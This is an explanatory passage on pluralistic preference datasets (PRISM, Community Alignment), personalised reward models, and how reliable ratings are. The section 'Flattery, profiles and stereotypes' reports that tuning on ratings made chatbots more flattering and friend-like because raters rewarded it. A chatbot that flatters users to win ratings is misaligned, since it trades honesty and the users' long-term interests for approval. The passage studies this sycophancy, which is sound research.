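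Measures that protect users' privacy can also prevent their chats from being deleted. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their history. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but not if it has already de-identified them for training and separated them from the account. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. These steps make each company's staff less likely to learn who wrote a conversation, but a conversation about a divorce may still identify both the user and their spouse, who had no way to opt out.

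## PRISM and Community Alignment: recording who the rater is

A thumbs-up on ChatGPT shows that one user liked an answer, but not whether people of another age, country or religion would. Two research datasets for text models, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, link each rater's judgements to a description of the rater. Researchers use them to find out whose preferences a model learns, and whether it can learn one person's preferences.

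### PRISM: a survey and six conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through Prolific in late 2023. They sought 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies to reach people elsewhere. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Participants gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

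Participants first filled in a survey about their age, religion, ethnicity, education and experience with chatbots. They described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. Most agreed that answers should be factual and helpful. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, whose importance they rated at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

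Each participant then held about six live conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation and gave two answers at every later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores.

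To rank the models, the researchers turned the scores into pairs and counted a gap of up to five points as a tie. If someone scored four answers 80, 62, 60 and 15, that gives five pairs with a winner and one tie, between 62 and 60. This method treats strict and generous raters alike, but it also counts a win of 80 over 62 as much as a win of 80 over 15.

### How much the choice of raters matters

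The models' ranking depended on whose ratings counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, a small Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among raters in Africa. Some of this is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. People also asked about different things, but raters who asked near-identical questions still differed in what they preferred. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked more or less "Does God exist?"

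The PRISM team also let small groups choose a model for everyone else. Each group picked the model it rated highest, and the team checked how other people had rated that model. Groups of ten chose worse than groups of 100, and groups of men tended to choose models that other people liked less. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better on average for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the rater's favourite in only 45% of its appearances, usually against three others.

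### Answers that are too alike

Raters can only reveal a preference if the answers differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious user's choice may reveal whether they like short sentences, but not whether they would like a reply that draws on their faith.

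To see how often this happens, the Meta-led team surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov made the samples nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips, with four answers apiece. The answers to most prompts varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world:

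- *Traditional or secular-rational* values: religion and custom, or reason and social change.
- *Survival or self-expression* values: economic and physical security, or individual autonomy.

In every country, the average person was close to the middle, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. Nearly all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English gave secular and self-expressive answers, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help.

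The remedy was to have one model write all four answers together and to instruct it to make them "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. On average, it raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded answer from 30% to 53%. At those rates, someone who opens six conversations, the median in PRISM, would see a traditional answer in about one of them with ordinary sampling and in three or four with the new method.

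The team then tested whether a model could learn values from each kind of set. It paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, such as traditional values. The team trained models on these labels with DPO and other methods, and GPT-4o compared the trained models with the originals. Models trained on the independent answers or on PRISM's original answers won about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

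Using an AI judge both to label the data and to mark the results makes sense here, because the question was whether a consistent preference can be learned from a given set of answers, and the judge applied the same preference each time. It would be a serious flaw in a test of what people want. Real raters may choose for other reasons, such as picking the traditional answer because it is clearer, so varied answers make it possible to detect a preference about values but don't guarantee that the label records one.

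The team used the method to build Community Alignment, in which 3,603 hired raters from the same five countries made 233,319 choices, 66% of them in languages other than English. Raters picked the best of four answers, so each choice gives three pairs. They completed training and attention tests, and earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, several times the PRISM rate. They explained their reasons for 44% of the choices. The median rater made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. This is rarely possible with PRISM, because its raters wrote their own prompts.

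### Fitting a reward model to one person

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, designed a reward model that adapts to a new person after a few choices. Like the image profiles described earlier, it gives each user personal weights, but only two of them:

score for user u = weight 1 × base score 1 + weight 2 × base score 2

Training works as follows:

1. An existing reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and two functions shared by all users turn the list into two base scores.
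2. The program gives a user the shared starting weights and adjusts them slightly to fit a tenth of that user's choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. It tests the adjusted weights on the user's other choices.
4. It uses the errors from that test to improve the starting weights and the base scores, so that the next user's small adjustment will work better.
5. Users whose choices it predicts badly count for more in step 4, so that the model doesn't just serve the people who are easiest to predict.

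Once training is over, a new user needs only step 2. Suppose both starting weights are 0.5, and the answer the user chose beats the other by 2 on the first base score but trails by 1 on the second. The gap is 0.5, so the model gave the user's choice a 62% chance. Each weight then moves by

change = step size × (1 − forecast) × difference in base score

With a step size of 0.5, far larger than those used in practice, the weights become 0.88 and 0.31. The gap grows to 1.44, and the predicted probability of that choice rises to 81%.

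Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and on a set of Reddit posts with two summaries each. The accuracies below are averages over users.

| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| existing model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| one shared model trained on everybody's choices | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| personalised, same existing model | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| personalised, newer existing model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

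The shared model seems to have started from the older existing model, so the third row is a fairer comparison than the fourth. By that comparison, personalisation added half a point on PRISM and one point on Reddit, whereas training on everyone's choices had added about five points on each. The Reddit test used 50 choices from each new user, but PRISM users had only about six conversations each, and the researchers kept half of those for testing. Few services get that much data from one person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions an early Arena dataset in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each.

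More data per person may not be enough. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

weights for user u = shared weights + deviation for u

Setting every deviation to zero makes it easy to measure what personalisation contributes. In a test on 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, the shared part predicted choices about three points better than the existing reward model, but the deviations added no measurable accuracy (−0.07 points, with a margin of 0.19). For new users with only five pairs, the deviations lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 pairs brought no gain. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

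The method can detect differences in taste between raters. On artificial raters with opposite tastes, a shared model scored 52%, while a model using each rater's own weights scored 91%. Eldagla and colleagues also found that a software bug had affected the higher published results of LoRe, an earlier personalised model. Their result for text doesn't prove that people's tastes are the same, because the model may have missed preferences that are weak or that its list of numbers doesn't capture. But it is far below the eight-point gain that Bai and colleagues reported for images.

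### The raters come back

Accuracy on old choices is an indirect test, since what matters is whether people like the personalised chatbot. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's raters to return in September 2025, and 530 of them compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. All four received the same prompt, and participants chose their favourite of the first replies.

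| Chatbot | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, with ten learned tokens for this person | 31.8% |
| tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| ordinary Llama model | 22.0% |
| Llama model given a written description of this person | 17.7% |

Both tuned chatbots clearly beat the ordinary one, but the personal tokens added little. After longer conversations, people rated the personalised version 1.5 points out of 100 above the version trained on everyone.

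The written descriptions did worse than no personalisation, largely because they led to shorter replies and people preferred longer ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by about 1.6. Length also explained much of the advantage of the chatbot trained on pooled ratings, but the personalised one kept a significant lead over the ordinary model after the researchers adjusted for length.

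### Flattery, profiles and stereotypes

Tuning on these ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more eager to act like a friend, by 0.5 and 0.6 points on ten-point scales, and made their replies more specific by about 0.5 points. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for acting like a friend. Multiplying these figures suggests that the change in specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points, and the other two changes by about 1.8 together. People did reward useful detail, but nearly half of this estimated gain came from traits that may do harm over time. Both tuned chatbots had this problem, and personal tuning could make it worse for someone who always rewards agreement.

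The data needed for personalisation also reveals an unusual amount about the raters. PRISM links a person's religion, ethnicity and stated values to conversations about abortion, war and family troubles. The PRISM team removed names and checked for identifying details. It also bans users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but admits that privacy risks remain. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that Community Alignment also holds extensive information about its raters.

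PRISM's returning raters were fairly comfortable with personalisation based on what they had deliberately told a company. On average, they scored the acceptability of methods such as rating answers or stating preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

A company that has collected too few choices from one person might rely on the preferences of that person's group instead. Suppose 60% of older users prefer a formal answer and 60% of younger users prefer a casual one. A chatbot that chooses a style by age alone will give 40% of users the style they like less, and they may find the assumption insulting. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's values differed much more within countries than between them, so nationality would have been a poor guide to a person's values.

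Even a detailed profile only partly predicts what a person will prefer. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant using their demographics, values and instructions for AI. Given the same four conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Group labels are still useful for checking whether a model serves some people badly. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that education and past experience of toxic content helped explain why raters disagreed about harm. That is a reason to recruit raters who differ in these ways, but not to guess an individual's opinion from their background.

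### Are the answers preferences at all?

Personalisation assumes that each rater has a preference to learn. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether this is true before deciding how to combine people's answers. They draw on the work of Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people gave almost random answers when surveys asked them the same political question months apart. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

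They distinguish four kinds of response. The table shows one example of each from PRISM, where the same person scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind | What the rater scored | Scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-attitude: no opinion to report | a polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | exclude it |
| constructed preference: a judgement made up on the spot | a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | ask a better question |
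| measurement artefact: the task went wrong | a reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 | fix the task or screen raters |
| genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 | train on it |

The constructed preference is the hardest to deal with. The rater may have seen the neutral reply as balanced one time and evasive the next, and both readings are reasonable. The preference carries some information, but it depends on which reading came to mind.

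Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored near-identical material twice, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent by this measure. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and a person may well have a reason to score different replies differently. The researchers classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model all matched, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. They based these judgements partly on the subject matter, so a greeting could hardly be classified as anything but a non-attitude. Because they classified only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

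PluriHarms had 100 raters each score how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this test, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

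inconsistency = variance of the scores within a theme / variance expected from random prompts

The researchers split the raters at the median, so "inconsistent" here means the less consistent half. The consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of about 18.6% matches the two counts added together, so it appears to overstate the effect of filtering.

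The measure is also questionable because it isn't based on repeated questions. A rater who scores five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 may be carefully separating harmless requests from dangerous ones, and might give the same scores a month later. Yet someone who gives all five a 90 looks more consistent by this measure. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter.

Both datasets contain ratings, which can change even when the rater's preferences don't. A person in a bad mood may score four answers 20 points lower and still rank them in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better. They are concerned about vague or value-laden questions. They don't show that cleaning the data improves a reward model.

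### Can a noisy choice still be useful?

The main counterargument is that an unstable choice can still carry a usable signal. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference, with a gap of 1.1 between the two options' scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. Pure non-attitudes also do limited harm if they are random, because they narrow A's lead without reversing it.

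The average fails when raters without an opinion lean the same way, as hurried raters may. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have an opinion and 70% of them prefer A. If the other 40 all pick B because it is longer, A loses 42 to 58. A noise model that assumes random errors won't correct this bias.

*PRISM-X* gives mixed evidence on how reliable the ratings are. Two years after rating chatbots in 2023, the same people preferred chatbots trained on those ratings, so the ratings can't have been mostly noise. Of the returning raters, 92% still agreed with what they had written about how an AI should behave, although seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. But when they both scored and ranked the same four conversations, their favourite matched only 69% of the time. Part of what the chatbots had learned was also to write longer replies.

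Noise is a bigger problem for personalisation, because errors that cancel out across 1,500 people may not cancel out across one person's 19 choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the questions, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also say judging one rater's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, roughly the total number of choices a typical PRISM rater made.
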